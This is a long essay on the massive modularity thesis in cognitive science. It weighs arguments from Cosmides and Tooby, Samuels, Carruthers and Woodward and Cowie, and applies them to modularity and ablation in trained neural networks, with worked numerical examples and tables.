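where *C* is the cost to the helper, *B* is the benefit to the relative, and *r* is their relatedness, which is 1/2 for full siblings. Suppose that helping her brother would cost a woman 3 units of reproductive success and bring him 4. By Hamilton's rule she should not help, since 3 is more than half of 4. But her brother's evolved interest is in getting help whenever half her cost is less than his benefit, and 1.5 is less than 4. Her mother is equally related to both children, so her interest is in help whenever the cost is less than the benefit, and 3 is less than 4. The woman cannot observe the long-run effect on her genes, and the people who might teach her have an interest in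 teaching her a different rule. Selection can still favour the right tendency, because over many generations the people who have it leave more copies of it.

The last reason is combinatorial explosion. Cosmides and Tooby argue that a system without specialised knowledge has to evaluate every alternative it can define, and that no animal has time to do this. For example, if a plan has ten steps with ten options at each, there are 10^10 possible plans. A mind that checked a thousand plans a second would need nearly four months to check them all.

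### A general mechanism with a library

Samuels replies that both arguments leave out another possible kind of mind. In his library model, a general-purpose mechanism reasons using inherited bodies of specialised knowledge, for example about physical objects, numbers or other people's minds. The model can include modules for vision and language, but reasoning and forming beliefs do not depend on a separate mechanism for each domain.

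A mind of this kind avoids all three difficulties. Its library can contain the different standards of error for sex and for helping, so the mind doesn't have to learn them. It can also contain Hamilton's rule, or some approximation to it, and facts that shorten the search. If specialised knowledge leaves only two sensible options at each of the ten steps, 1,024 plans remain, and the search that took nearly four months now takes about a second. The knowledge shortens the search by the same amount whether it belongs to a dedicated mechanism or a general one looks it up.

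Samuels traces the problem to an ambiguity in "domain-general". The term can mean just that a mechanism isn't reserved for one domain, or also that it has no specialised knowledge or programs. Cosmides and Tooby's reasons count against a mechanism that is general in the stronger sense, which would leave the mind a blank slate. The library model is general only in the weaker sense.

The optimality argument has the same gap. Cosmides and Tooby write that specialised mechanisms should outperform more general ones "that fail to exploit these features", meaning the stable features of recurring situations. Samuels omits this qualification when he quotes the sentence, but it helps his case, because a general mechanism with a good library does exploit those features. Cosmides and Tooby come close to allowing for a library themselves, since they conclude that the specialised mechanisms should have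 domain-specific procedures "or operate over domain-specific representations, or both". On a generous reading, they and Samuels disagree only about whether the mechanisms that use the specialised information must themselves be specialised.

Barrett and Kurzban complain that critics of massive modularity don't engage with functional specialisation, the main reason for believing in modules. This doesn't seem true of Samuels, who accepts for the sake of argument that the mind needs specialised structure but asks why that structure has to be a mechanism.

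Samuels claims only that nobody has given a good reason to expect a library to do worse than modules, not that it would do as well in every respect. Carruthers, in *The Mind is a System of Modules Shaped by Natural Selection*, offers one possible reason. A general learning system would have to handle its tasks one after another, which causes delays, or handle many at once with the same apparatus, which he doubts anyone could organise except in a modular way. A forager who has to watch for snakes while judging whether a companion is lying could well benefit from having a separate mechanism for each task. Samuels points out that the brain probably processes knowledge in parallel, so a large library needn't be slow to use, but this doesn't settle whether one mechanism can work on several unrelated problems at the same time. Specialised mechanisms may therefore still be faster, though neither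 philosopher estimates by how much.

### Evidence that fits both models

Carruthers also supports modularity with evidence that people can lose one mental ability and keep others. Samuels examines the best-developed case, the supposed module for understanding other minds. In a standard test, Sally puts a marble in one place and leaves, and Anne moves it. The person taking the test has to say where Sally will look for it, which requires understanding that Sally has a false belief. Four-year-olds usually pass. Many autistic adolescents and adults, including some with IQs in the normal range, have had considerable difficulty with such tests. Yet people with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition, routinely pass even though their average IQ is in the 50s or 60s.

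A module for understanding minds may be impaired in autism and intact in Williams syndrome, but the library model can explain the results equally well if the two groups differ in a body of *knowledge* about minds. Carruthers objected that autism should then be curable by teaching people the missing facts. Samuels answers that a particular region of the brain may store this knowledge, so if that region is damaged, teaching won't help because there is nowhere to store the facts. The psychologist Helen Tager-Flusberg later found that people with Williams syndrome fail more advanced tests about other minds. This doesn't decide the matter either, because the module might be partly damaged, the module might be intact while more general processes fail, or the knowledge might be intact while the general mechanism is too weak to use it on harder problems.

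Ablation experiments on neural networks face the same difficulty. If silencing a group of neurons impairs a model's performance on geography but not on arithmetic, those neurons may run a procedure specialised for geography, or they may store geographical facts that the rest of the network processes the same way it processes other facts. Since either could produce this result, it doesn't show that the network has a separate mechanism for each task.

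### Specialised hardware and specialised programs

Even if the mind has specialised procedures as well as specialised knowledge, it needn't have a separate device for each. Samuels notes that Cosmides and Tooby describe modules in two ways, as dedicated minicomputers and as subroutines in a large program. A pocket calculator is specialised hardware, whereas an ordinary computer is general-purpose hardware that can run specialised programs, such as a word processor or a web browser.

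Specialised hardware implies specialised programs. A calculator, for example, follows a procedure for arithmetic. But specialised programs don't require specialised hardware, since one processor can run several of them. A mind could therefore have modular programs without modular hardware. Samuels criticises the weaker claim, that the mind's programs are modular. If the general arguments fail to establish that claim, they also fail to establish the stronger claim about hardware.

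His library differs from both because it contains knowledge, not programs. An item of knowledge is true or false, whereas a program gives instructions that work well or badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia, citing a 2000 paper by Samuels, instead describes general devices with access to a library of specialised programs. A mind like that would count as modular in its programs, so this version of the library challenges only the claim that the mind's hardware is modular.

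In a neural network, knowledge is hard to distinguish from programs, because the same weights store what the network has learned from its data and determine how it computes its output.

### When flexibility wins

Woodward and Cowie dispute Premise 3 on different grounds. They deny that specialised devices are usually superior, citing the philosopher Elliott Sober's point that the better strategy depends on how much the environment varies, how harmful different mistakes are, and how many resources it takes to build the ability to tell situations apart.

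A simple model shows how the first two matter. Suppose that an animal can either inherit a fixed response to some situation or learn a response for itself. The right response is worth 10 units of fitness and a wrong one costs *E* units. Learning costs 2 units and finds the right response 90% of the time. If the inherited response is right with probability *p*, its advantage over learning is

$$(p - 0.9)(10 + E) + 2$$

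The numbers are invented, but they show how the ranking can change:

| Chance that the inherited response is right | Fitness if mistakes cost nothing (*E* = 0) | Fitness if mistakes are costly (*E* = 40) |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | Inherited 9.5, learned 7 | Inherited 7.5, learned 3 |
| 80% | Inherited 8, learned 7 | Inherited 0, learned 3 |
| 50% | Inherited 5, learned 7 | Inherited −15, learned 3 |

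An inherited response does better than learning in a stable environment, especially when mistakes are costly, while learning does better in a highly variable one. At intermediate variability (the middle row), the better option depends on the cost of a mistake. Woodward and Cowie cite evidence that the climate and social surroundings of early hominids were highly unstable, which would have favoured flexible behaviour and the rapid use of new information.

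Carruthers would accept much of this but deny that it counts against modules, because he thinks most of the proposed modules are systems for *learning*. A desert ant calculates the distance and direction of a food source from its own movements and the sun's position, and can use the result either to carry food home or to go back for more. Its behaviour is flexible, but the system that does the calculation couldn't learn English grammar, whereas a child's language system can learn the grammar of whichever language people speak nearby.

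This reply seems good but limited. Fixed responses are unlikely to work well in an unstable environment, but a specialised learner can still be useful if the same kind of problem keeps coming back with different details. It is less useful if the kinds of problem change too. So Sober's point doesn't refute Premise 3, but it means the premise has to be checked for each problem and environment rather than treated as a general rule.

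### The argument from tractability

Carruthers has a further argument that doesn't depend on which problems our ancestors faced. (He has another from the way complex organisms evolve step by step.) It runs as follows:

1. The mind works by computation.
2. Non-modular, holistic processes are computationally intractable, meaning that they would take far more time or other resources than a brain has.
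3. So the mind must consist wholly or largely of modules.

He supports the second premise by appealing to combinatorial explosion again. A process that had to consult everything a person believes, or even a large part of it, would never finish. So each process must be isolated from most of the mind's contents, which is the weak, wide-scope kind of encapsulation.

In a 2005 paper described in the Stanford Encyclopedia, Samuels answers that tractability requires only that a process not *search* everything it has *access* to. For example, a computer with access to an alphabetical list of a million names can find any one of them by checking only about 20. It checks the middle name, discards the half of the list that cannot contain the target, and repeats.

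Carruthers's own example arguably supports this answer. He describes a simple module for practical reasoning that takes the strongest current desire and searches for beliefs about what would satisfy it. Any belief in memory can serve as input. He suggests that the module might stop after a set number of steps and move to the next desire. He attributes its tractability to the few simple operations it can perform, but the stopping rule seems to matter just as much, and a general-purpose mechanism could have one too.

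Encapsulation doesn't guarantee tractability either. A program that finds the shortest round trip through 20 towns by comparing every route has to compare about 6 × 10^16 routes, even if the only information it uses is the distances between the towns. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that the philosopher Brooke-Wilson (2023) also concludes that encapsulation is neither necessary nor sufficient for tractability. It adds that the last step of the argument also fails, because a system can be closed to some information without being a module.

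Carruthers also appeals to artificial intelligence, where he says almost everyone assumes modularity. He describes the successes of distributed neural networks as limited and mostly confined to recognising patterns. That description was reasonable in the early 2000s, but it no longer is. Language models now solve many kinds of reasoning problems without engineers first dividing up the work. This doesn't prove that holistic processing is tractable, since Han and colleagues found considerable specialisation inside such models.

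### Routing information to the right module

Even if each module performs its task well, something has to send it the right information. Fodor called this the input problem. Suppose one module handles social exchanges and another handles physical threats, and vision and hearing deliver a description of someone holding out a hand. Before either module can process that description, some other process has to determine which module should receive it, and that process must handle scenes of every kind. It would therefore be general-purpose, so the mind would not be entirely modular.

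According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the psychologist Clark Barrett answers by comparing specialised mental systems to enzymes. Molecules mix in a cell, and each enzyme binds only to those that fit its shape, so nothing has to deliver each molecule to the right enzyme. In the same way, perceptual systems could put their outputs into a shared workspace, and each specialised system would respond only to items that match its template. It would then return its results in a form that other systems can use.

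Barrett's model removes the need for a dispatcher, so the input problem doesn't show that a fully modular mind is impossible. Whether the model works for a given module depends on how easy its inputs are to recognise. A template for faces can rely on shape. But an outstretched hand may be offering a trade, asking for help or threatening a blow, and telling these apart can take a lot of background knowledge. If a module's template has to include that knowledge, much of the reasoning the module was meant to do happens before it switches on. The library model has a similar problem, since its general mechanism has to find the relevant knowledge before using it.

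A related difficulty is that people combine information from different domains in a single thought. Carruthers suggests that language combines it, and cites navigation experiments. Researchers showed rats where food was in a rectangular enclosure, disoriented them and put them back. The rats searched equally often in the correct corner and the one diagonally opposite, which has the same arrangement of long and short walls, even when a strong scent or pattern on one wall distinguished the two. Young children made the same mistake in a room with one coloured wall. Adults made it only while repeating speech aloud, which occupied their language system, and not while repeating a complex rhythm. These results are some evidence for a separate geometrical system that doesn't use colour. It is more speculative that language combines the two kinds of information.

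### Which premises survive

Fodor also rightly denied that massive modularity follows from the claim that the mind is an adaptation. Selection could have produced a general reasoner with a good store of knowledge, which would be as much an adaptation as a set of modules. He thought the reverse inference, from modularity to adaptation, was valid, except in the case of language. That is less certain, because modules may also form through learning. Carruthers himself treats the existence of modules and their evolutionary origin as separate questions.

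Premises 1 and 2 withstand these objections, at least in outline, and Premise 3 withstands them in a weaker form. Cosmides and Tooby give good reasons to think that a mind with inherited, specialised structure would do better than a blank slate, and their arguments deserve weight even though they don't also prove that the structure consists of modules. But Premise 3 is a comparison between modules and *all* non-modular systems, including a general mechanism with specialised knowledge.

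To apply the odds test, suppose that a blank slate, a library and a set of modules each start with a probability of one third, and that our ancestors would have had no chance of surviving with a blank slate and a 0.9 chance with either of the others. Given that they survived, the probability of modules rises from 0.33 to 0.5. The whole increase comes from ruling out the blank slate, and the odds between modules and a library are still even. To change those odds, we would need evidence that one of the two solves the problems better, or direct evidence about how the mind works. Samuels is pessimistic about general arguments and expects that any good case for massive modularity must come from evidence for particular modules.

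## Why a function does not reveal the mechanism that performs it

Evolutionary psychologists have proposed many modules, usually by a method that Woodward and Cowie call reverse engineering. A researcher notes that people have an ability, such as catching cheaters, conjectures that it solved a problem our ancestors faced, and proposes that natural selection built a specialised mechanism for it. Woodward and Cowie object that nobody can infer a mind's structure from its functions alone, because identifying those functions correctly already requires some knowledge of the structure.

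### How one patient changed the list of functions

Research on human memory is an example. By the 1940s, neurophysiologists had concluded that memory is spread over the whole brain. Surgeons then removed much of both temporal lobes from a patient known as H.M. to treat his severe epilepsy. Afterwards he remembered much of his earlier life and could hold new information for a few seconds, but he could not form new long-term memories. His case suggested that short-term and long-term memory are different functions that depend on different brain systems, and that the areas that form long-term memories aren't the ones that store them.

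The operation also changed views about the hippocampus. Researchers had grouped it with the amygdala in the limbic system, which they thought handled emotion. But H.M. and other patients with severe memory problems had damage to the hippocampus, so it apparently mattered for memory too. Later work linked it especially to learning about space. The early patients also had damage to the amygdala, which suggested that it too contributes to memory. Woodward and Cowie note that the amygdala's role in memory is still controversial, because later studies found that damage to the hippocampus alone causes amnesia.

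In people with intact brains, the abilities involved in remembering normally work together, so success at remembering doesn't show where one function ends and another begins. Researchers revised their list of functions and their map of the brain together, using each to inform the other.

### The headless fossil bird

Evolutionary psychologists use "function" in a historical sense, in which a mechanism's function is whatever it did in the past that led natural selection to preserve it. (In another common sense, its function is whatever it contributes to the system now.) They therefore start their list of functions from the problems our ancestors had to solve, rather than relying only on present behaviour.

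Woodward and Cowie think that a lack of evidence makes this difficulty worse. Thinking leaves no clear marks on fossils, as the biologist Richard Lewontin has often pointed out, and humans have no living relatives close enough to fill the gap. They also see a problem of principle, which they illustrate with an example from the philosophers Stotz and Griffiths. If a fossil bird had a reinforced beak and skull like a woodpecker's, we could infer that it lived in a forest and ate insects from under bark. If the head were missing, we could not tell that the bird had to solve the problem of reaching those insects, which a bird with a different beak would not have faced. *Dancing in the Dark* (Stotz and Griffiths, 2001) claims more generally that we can reconstruct the pressures that shaped the mind only as far as we already understand its structure.

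We can be sure that the headless bird had to eat and avoid predators, but a problem described that broadly doesn't predict any particular mechanism. Owls and hummingbirds both have to eat, and they do it in very different ways.

### The one-to-one assumption

To infer a module from even a correctly identified function, researchers must also assume that each function has one mechanism of its own. Woodward and Cowie call this the one-to-one assumption and attribute it to evolutionary psychologists, quoting Carruthers as support. But their quotation leaves out a qualification. Carruthers wrote that distinct functions predict "distinct (if often overlapping) mechanisms".

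Inferring a mechanism from a function requires assuming that each function has its own mechanism. If one mechanism can perform several functions, or several mechanisms can combine to perform one, then many arrangements could perform the same function, and the function isn't evidence for any particular one.

In vision, the processes that identify an object may also produce information about its distance, so one mechanism could serve two functions. Judging depth is a plausible example of one function that uses several mechanisms, because it relies on at least partly separate mechanisms for different cues, such as the difference between the two eyes' images and the way near objects hide far ones. Face recognition also involves at least five brain regions besides the areas in the fusiform gyrus that researchers usually cite.

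A very small network illustrates the problem. Its inputs are two numbers, *a* and *b*, and its jobs are to report the larger, the smaller and the gap between them. A single ReLU unit is enough for all three. Its activation *r* is the amount by which *a* exceeds *b*, or zero if *a* isn't larger, and the outputs are

$$\text{larger} = b + r \qquad \text{smaller} = a - r \qquad \text{gap} = 2r - a + b$$

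Another network could have three copies of this unit, one for each output. The two networks give the same answers to every input and differ only in what happens when someone damages them. For *a* = 5 and *b* = 3:

| Intervention | Larger | Smaller | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (either network) | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Silence the single shared unit | 3 | 5 | −2 |
| Silence the copy that serves "larger" | 3 | 3 | 2 |
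| Cut the shared unit's link to "larger" | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Someone who knew only that a network did all three jobs perfectly could not tell whether it had one mechanism or three.

It is also unclear how many functions to count. Carruthers lists estimating numerosity, or how many things are present, as a function that probably has its own mechanism. But Woodward and Cowie point out that this requires picking out individual objects, which requires perceiving depth and edges, which in turn requires perceiving boundaries of brightness and colour. Some of these functions also serve other tasks. Depth perception helps to detect motion, for instance, and picking out objects helps to recognise them. Estimating numerosity is itself a step in larger tasks, such as taking part in a psychology experiment. The one-to-one assumption therefore does not settle whether numerosity should have a single module,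 a module for each step, or only a share in a module for something larger.

### Old parts with new jobs

The assumption also fits badly with how evolution works. According to Carruthers, evolution typically adds new special-purpose items to an organism. Woodward and Cowie reply that natural selection usually adapts existing parts to new tasks, and that the parts often keep their old tasks as well. Biologists call this exaptation. Feathers first kept animals warm and were later used for flight and mating displays. The same Hox genes control the development of a chicken's legs and wings.

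Some abilities may be by-products, with no mechanism that evolved for them. In 1979 Lewontin and Stephen Jay Gould named such by-products spandrels, after the roughly triangular spaces left when a dome rests on arches. Woodward and Cowie give a possible example from speech. People can divide a continuous stream of sound into phonemes, the units that distinguish one word from another, and there is evidence that this ability is a by-product of how mammalian brains already processed sound. If so, it would be a mistake to infer from the ability that selection built a module for it, even though the ability is real and useful.

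Reuse seems to be common in the brain. Anderson (2010), in *Neural reuse*, reviewed 1,469 brain-imaging experiments in eleven domains, including vision, language, emotion and mathematics. Each experiment compared activity during a task with activity during a control task, to remove activity common to both. A typical region of the cortex was active in nine of the eleven domains.

Anderson and Penner-Wilger (2013), in *Neural Reuse in the Evolution and Development of the Brain*, report a test of whether domains differ in the regions they use or in how those regions work together. For each domain, the researchers linked two regions if they were active in the same tasks more often than their separate rates of activity would predict. They then compared pairs of domains using Dice's coefficient,

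$$D = \frac{2o}{n_1 + n_2}$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of regions (or links) in the two domains and *o* is the number they share. For example, two domains with ten regions each and six in common have an overlap of 12/20, or 0.6. The average overlap was in fact 0.60 for regions but only 0.09 for links. Random networks of the same size had overlaps of 0.50 and 0.14. Different domains therefore use many of the same regions, but in different combinations.

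Anderson explains this by distinguishing a region's "working", the low-level operation it performs, from the many "uses" to which that operation contributes. In the three-job network, the shared unit's working is to compute how far *a* exceeds *b*, and its uses are the three outputs.

These imaging results are limited evidence, because two tasks can activate the same region through different neurons. When the researchers divided the brain into 1,054 smaller regions, those with enough data were active in an average of five domains, a smaller but still considerable overlap. A region can also be active in a task that doesn't depend on it. Anderson and Penner-Wilger have more direct evidence in one case. Some areas involved in telling one's fingers apart are also active in number tasks, and stimulating the brain disrupted both abilities in studies.

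Experiments on touch also suggest that a brain area can have inputs that are normally hidden. When researchers cut the median nerve in a monkey's hand, the area of cortex that normally responds to it almost immediately began responding to other nerves. Buller and Hardcastle (2000), in *Evolutionary Psychology, Meet Developmental Neurobiology*, infer from the speed of the change that these inputs existed before the cut. They call brain systems "domain dominant" instead of "domain specific" because each deals mostly, but not only, with one kind of information.

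*Reuse in the brain and elsewhere* (2010), a commentary on Anderson's article, disputes his claim that reuse is a fundamental principle of brain organisation. Reuse also occurs in chemistry, genetics, physics and language. Languages, for example, reuse speech sounds for reasons specific to speaking and hearing. Neural reuse may similarly be several separate phenomena that happen to converge. But the case against the one-to-one assumption requires only that reuse be common, whatever its causes.

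### When the claim becomes trivial

Defining "module" as whatever performs a given function makes the one-to-one assumption true but, Woodward and Cowie argue, trivial. Every function then has exactly one module, even if that module extends over the whole brain and shares all its parts with others. The network with one hidden unit would have three modules. Evolutionary psychologists nearly always assume more about modules, such as that damage can disable one and spare the rest, or that selection can change one separately. Knowing that a system performs a function isn't enough to support these substantive claims.

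Wilson (2008), in *The Drink You Have When You're Not Having a Drink*, makes a similar charge against Carruthers's 2006 book *The Architecture of the Mind*. The title alludes to Australian advertisements for a non-alcoholic drink, and Wilson worries that Carruthers likewise offers modularity in name only. Carruthers introduces a module as a "dissociable functional component", which Wilson finds hardly different from a "faculty" or "part". Carruthers anticipates the complaint, saying that his specific proposals about the mind matter more than whether we call the components modules. Wilson agrees that the proposals are worth considering, but objects that anyone defending massive modularity must commit to an account of what a module is.

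The charge of triviality seems only partly fair. In his earlier chapter, Carruthers starts from a weak everyday sense of "module" but still requires the component to be isolable, like a tape deck that works without the CD player. He points out that personal memory might not meet this requirement, since it may be impossible to lose it and keep the rest of the mind intact. Because a claim of modularity could be false in this way, it isn't trivial, and it needs evidence that the component can be isolated. Knowing the component's function doesn't provide that evidence.

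### Shared parts and useful predictions

Carruthers accepts much of the biology that Woodward and Cowie use against him. He expects many modules to be inelegant assemblies of older parts, to contain smaller modules, and to pass their results to several other systems, so different modules may share components. He argues that damage could still disable one module and spare another that shares its parts, because the damage might break a link without destroying any shared component.

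He is right about this, as the last row of the table illustrates. Cutting the shared unit's link to one output disrupts that job but not the other two, just as silencing a dedicated copy would. But by this standard, every job with its own link to the output has its own module, even if all the jobs rely on the same hidden unit. Allowing shared parts also makes the thesis harder to test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people who do well in one area of high-level cognition tend to do well in others. This correlation seems to support a general mechanism, but modules that share parts could also produce it.

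Anderson thinks reuse is compatible with some kinds of modules. Reuse contradicts anatomical modularity, the view that each module has its own small, dedicated piece of brain, but several functional modules could share the same regions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher John Zerilli went further in 2020, arguing that the only separable units we find in the brain have little in common with the modules that psychologists propose.

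Another reply is that a hypothesis about what a mechanism is for can lead to testable predictions about which inputs it accepts and how it processes them. In Carruthers's example, researchers predicted from evolutionary considerations that people have separate systems for reasoning about social contracts and about risks. Experimenters then found that people use very different strategies for the two kinds of problem, even when the problems have the same structure. There is also evidence that brain damage can impair reasoning about social contracts and spare reasoning about risks. Carruthers concedes that the experiments don't entail modules, but a theory gains support when its surprising predictions come true.

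This is a good defence of using functions to choose hypotheses, but the support comes from the experiments, and in this case it is weaker than it first appears. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who have trouble reasoning about social exchange also seem to have other social impairments.

### Which objections apply to trained networks

Woodward and Cowie were writing about minds and brains, so applying their objections to trained networks extrapolates from their argument. Some of the objections clearly don't carry over. A network's developers don't have to guess at the conditions in which it developed, because they know the objective, have the training data and can save copies of the weights during training. Outsiders often lack access to a commercial model's training data, but the developers still have it, whereas the relevant facts about our ancestors may be lost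 for good.

The objections about genes don't apply to neural networks either. Woodward and Cowie doubt that genes could specify many detailed modules. They cite an argument they consider suggestive but not decisive, that humans have only 30,000 to 70,000 genes (an estimate from the time) but about 10^14 connections between neurons. They also cite evidence that the sizes of brain structures vary together across species, which would make it hard for selection to enlarge the region behind one module alone. Gradient descent has neither limitation, since it changes each weight separately and doesn't have to encode the result in a genome.

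The lesson of H.M. still applies to neural networks, where it is much easier to act on. His surgery was irreversible and damaged several structures at once, so researchers needed many further studies to tell their contributions apart. With a network, an experimenter can undo each ablation before trying the next. Researchers can therefore revise their ideas about function and structure together, as Woodward and Cowie recommend.

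The fossil-bird argument still holds in a weaker form, because the patterns a network can learn from its data depend on the network. If a text mentions a doctor and refers to her as "she" fifty words later, a network that receives only the last ten words can't use the earlier mention, so training can't teach it to keep track of the doctor. Researchers know how much text the network receives, which is like having the bird's head, but they have more difficulty telling which of several useful patterns a network has learned. An image classifier might recognise cows by their shape or by the grass around them, and training rewards both methods equally as long as every cow in the data stands on grass.

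The one-to-one assumption is just as doubtful for networks as for minds. The three-job network with one hidden unit and the one with three produce identical outputs, so we can't tell them apart from the objective alone. We also can't assume that networks reuse parts as brains do. Anderson expects reuse in brains because old circuits were already available when new functions evolved, but a network often learns many tasks at once. Fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further on a new task, is a closer parallel to evolution. When Csordás and colleagues trained networks on two separate additions, the networks typically learned two mechanisms for the one function, which violates the one-to-one assumption in the opposite direction from reuse.

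Nested functions make it hard to infer modules in neural networks too. A model that does well on all 46 of Han and colleagues' tasks might have 46 modules, four (one for each domain), or a larger number corresponding to steps the tasks share. We can't tell from its scores alone which level to expect modules at.

Training can also produce spandrels, which are by-products of what was trained. Suppose someone trains the three-job network only to report the larger and smaller numbers. A tester who adds a step that subtracts one output from the other will find that the system reports gaps perfectly, even though training didn't build a mechanism for gaps. Similarly, a language model's basic training rewards only predicting the next token, so its other abilities are either means to better prediction or by-products. Addition is probably a means, at least in part, since it helps to predict what follows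 "86 + 15 =". Translation between two languages that never appear together in the training data may well be a by-product of learning each language separately. A high score on a translation test would not show whether the ability was a means or a by-product.

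## Conditions under which evolution and training produce modular networks

Even if many mechanisms can perform the same function, the process that builds a system may produce some of them more easily than others. The best argument for expecting modules is that a complex system is much easier to build step by step if it consists of stable parts.

### Two watchmakers

The economist Herbert Simon made this case with a parable in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). Hora and Tempus both make watches of about 1,000 parts. Tempus's watch falls to pieces whenever he puts it down unfinished, for instance to answer the phone. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. When he is interrupted, he loses only the subassembly he is working on, so he prospers while Tempus loses his shop.

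Suppose that the chance of an interruption while adding any one part is *p*. To finish an assembly of *n* parts, a watchmaker needs *n* uninterrupted additions in a row. The average number of additions he has to attempt is

$$E(n) = \frac{(1-p)^{-n} - 1}{p}$$

With *p* = 0.01, Tempus needs about 2.3 million additions per watch. Hora completes 111 assemblies (100 small, ten larger and the watch itself) at an average of 10.6 additions each, so he needs about 1,174 and is about 2,000 times faster.

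Simon's own estimate is about 4,000, which he gets by multiplying three ratios. Hora has to complete 111 times as many assemblies. Tempus loses about 100 parts of work at each interruption and Hora about five, a ratio of 20. Tempus completes only about 44 attempts in a million, while Hora completes nine in ten, a ratio of about 20,000. The result is about twice too high because Simon counts five parts for each of Hora's attempts, when most of them succeed and use all ten. Simon warns against taking the number seriously, and he thinks the model probably understates the advantage of subassemblies by a large factor.

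The size of the advantage depends heavily on how often the phone rings:

| Chance of interruption per part | Additions Tempus needs | Additions Hora needs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2,316,000 | 1,174 | 2,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,720 | 1,116 | 1.5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,052 | 1,111 | 0.95 |
| None | 1,000 | 1,110 | 0.90 |

If interruptions are rare, Tempus is slightly faster, because Hora has the extra work of joining his subassemblies. So the benefit of modules in this model comes entirely from the interruptions. Modules don't make the finished watch work any better, so a customer who tested only whether the watches kept time could not tell which man had made which.

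Simon applied the model to evolution by treating the parts as molecules that drift together and disperse again unless they reach a stable state. An earlier estimate by H. Jacobson left out stable intermediate forms and made the evolution of life look rather improbable. Simon's version, which includes these forms, gives much shorter times for evolution.

The parable fits gradient descent less well. Training adjusts all the weights gradually, and a half-trained network keeps its weights when training stops. The nearest counterpart to an interruption is probably interference, where a change that reduces error on one task increases it on another. Separate parts would protect against interference, but it isn't clear that interference is common enough in practice for training to produce them.

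### The argument from design

Carruthers endorses Simon's reasoning and applies it to the mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his argument from design, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Biological systems are designed systems, built up in increments.
2. When such systems are complex, they need to be a hierarchy of components that work on their own and that evolution can modify separately.
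3. The human mind is a complex biological system.
4. So the human mind is probably massively modular.

Most of the dispute is about Premise 2. The idea behind it is that if every change to one component disrupted the others, nearly all changes would be harmful and a complex organism could hardly improve.

Woodward and Cowie's example of lungs counts against this premise. Selection can't change the number of lungs without changing the symmetry of the whole body, so the symmetry, rather than the number of lungs, needs an evolutionary explanation. They suspect that selection also can't change many mental abilities on their own, given the evidence that brain structures change in size together across species.

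The lungs are a counterexample to the claim that every trait of a complex organism must be separately modifiable. They are weaker evidence against the claim that *most components* are. Selection can't easily give us a third lung, but it can probably change the lining of the lungs without changing the liver. The evidence about brain sizes is more relevant to the mind, although a region can also change what it does by changing its connections, without growing.

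Even if Premise 2 is true, it may not establish the kind of module Carruthers wants, because his modules also have inner workings that other systems cannot monitor. He argues that this follows from separate modifiability, since a system with access to another's inner workings would have to change whenever they did. The Stanford Encyclopedia questions this because a monitor could work the same way whatever it monitored. For example, a temperature gauge doesn't need to be redesigned each time engineers improve the engine.

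*Structural flaws* (2008) claims that the argument is unsound as a deduction, because a modular architecture isn't necessarily the best one, and even the best architecture need not have evolved. It also claims that the argument is too weak as an induction to support the kind of modularity Carruthers has in mind. The criticism of the deduction seems right. As an induction, the argument still gives some reason to expect some separation in systems that evolve in small steps, but it doesn't establish how much, or at what level.

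### Divisible tasks and divided networks

Some interpretability researchers expect modules in trained networks for a related reason. They argue that the world consists of fairly independent things, so the tasks it presents divide into parts. Knowledge of chess openings, for example, is rarely useful for predicting the weather. If a network learns to model such a world, its solution should divide along the same lines. *Neural Sculpting* (Patil, Michael and Dovrolis, 2023) starts from a similar premise, that natural tasks typically break down into a hierarchy of simpler sub-functions.

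The number of combinations a search has to try gives the argument some support. Suppose a task has two halves, each of which depends on ten on/off settings. Searching each half separately takes at most 2 × 1,024 = 2,048 tries, while searching all 20 settings together could take over a million.

But this saving requires a separate score for each half, and training normally provides only one score for the whole output. Suppose a network computes the price of an order by multiplying the readings of two parts, one for the quantity and one for the unit price. The order is for two items at 3 each, so the answer should be 6. The first part correctly gives 2, but the second gives 1, so the network outputs 2. The gradient of the squared error with respect to the first part's reading is 2 × (2 − 6) × 1, or −8. Gradient descent will therefore raise that reading above its correct value to compensate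 for the second part's mistake. Later examples may reverse this change, but the two parts are not learning independently, even though the task divides neatly between them.

Training may not produce a modular network even if one could do the task. Experimenters can test this by giving a network a task with known parts and varying the other demands on it.

### Goals that change

In 2005 the biologists Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon published an influential test of this kind. They evolved small neural networks by mutation and selection, not by gradient descent. Each network had to report whether the left and right halves of an image four pixels wide and two pixels high each contained a recognised pattern. The task has two obvious parts, but the networks evolved for this fixed goal weren't modular.

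In the other condition, the goal switched periodically between detecting whether both halves contained a pattern and detecting whether either did. Kashtan and Alon reported that these networks evolved one module for each half and a small final part that combined the results.

Such a network can adapt to each new goal with very few changes. Suppose that each module outputs 1 if it finds a pattern on its side and 0 if it doesn't, and that a final unit fires if the sum of the two outputs exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 1.5, the unit fires only if both sides contain a pattern, and with a threshold of 0.5, it fires if at least one does. Switching goals therefore requires changing only the threshold. In a network that mixes the two sides, the same switch could require adjusting many weights.

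The goals in this experiment shared subgoals. If each new goal had required unrelated patterns, preserving the old detectors would have been much less useful. The fixed goal alone did not produce modules, so the modularity can be attributed to the changes in goal.

The result may be fragile. In a later attempt to repeat the neural-network experiment with a simpler rule for choosing which networks reproduce, the networks did not become modular under either fixed or changing goals, even when the experimenters varied the mutation rate and population size. It wasn't an exact replication, but an effect that is supposed to explain modularity throughout biology should survive such differences.

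One possible explanation is that repeatedly switching between the same two goals favors networks that are good at that particular switch, whether or not they are modular. Modules would have a clearer advantage if the goals kept recombining familiar subgoals in new ways.

Language models may be in a slightly similar situation to this, since predicting different passages of text uses many of the same subskills in different ways. But training usually averages the error over many passages before each step, so the model doesn't have to readapt to one goal at a time. Kashtan and Alon's result therefore gives little reason to infer that language models contain modules.

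### A charge for connections

In 2013 Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson used almost the same image task but kept the goal fixed. They compared networks selected for performance alone with networks selected for both performance and having few connections, because connections between biological neurons take resources to build and maintain. Selection for performance alone again produced non-modular networks. When selection also favored fewer connections, the networks evolved separate modules for the left and right sides of the image.

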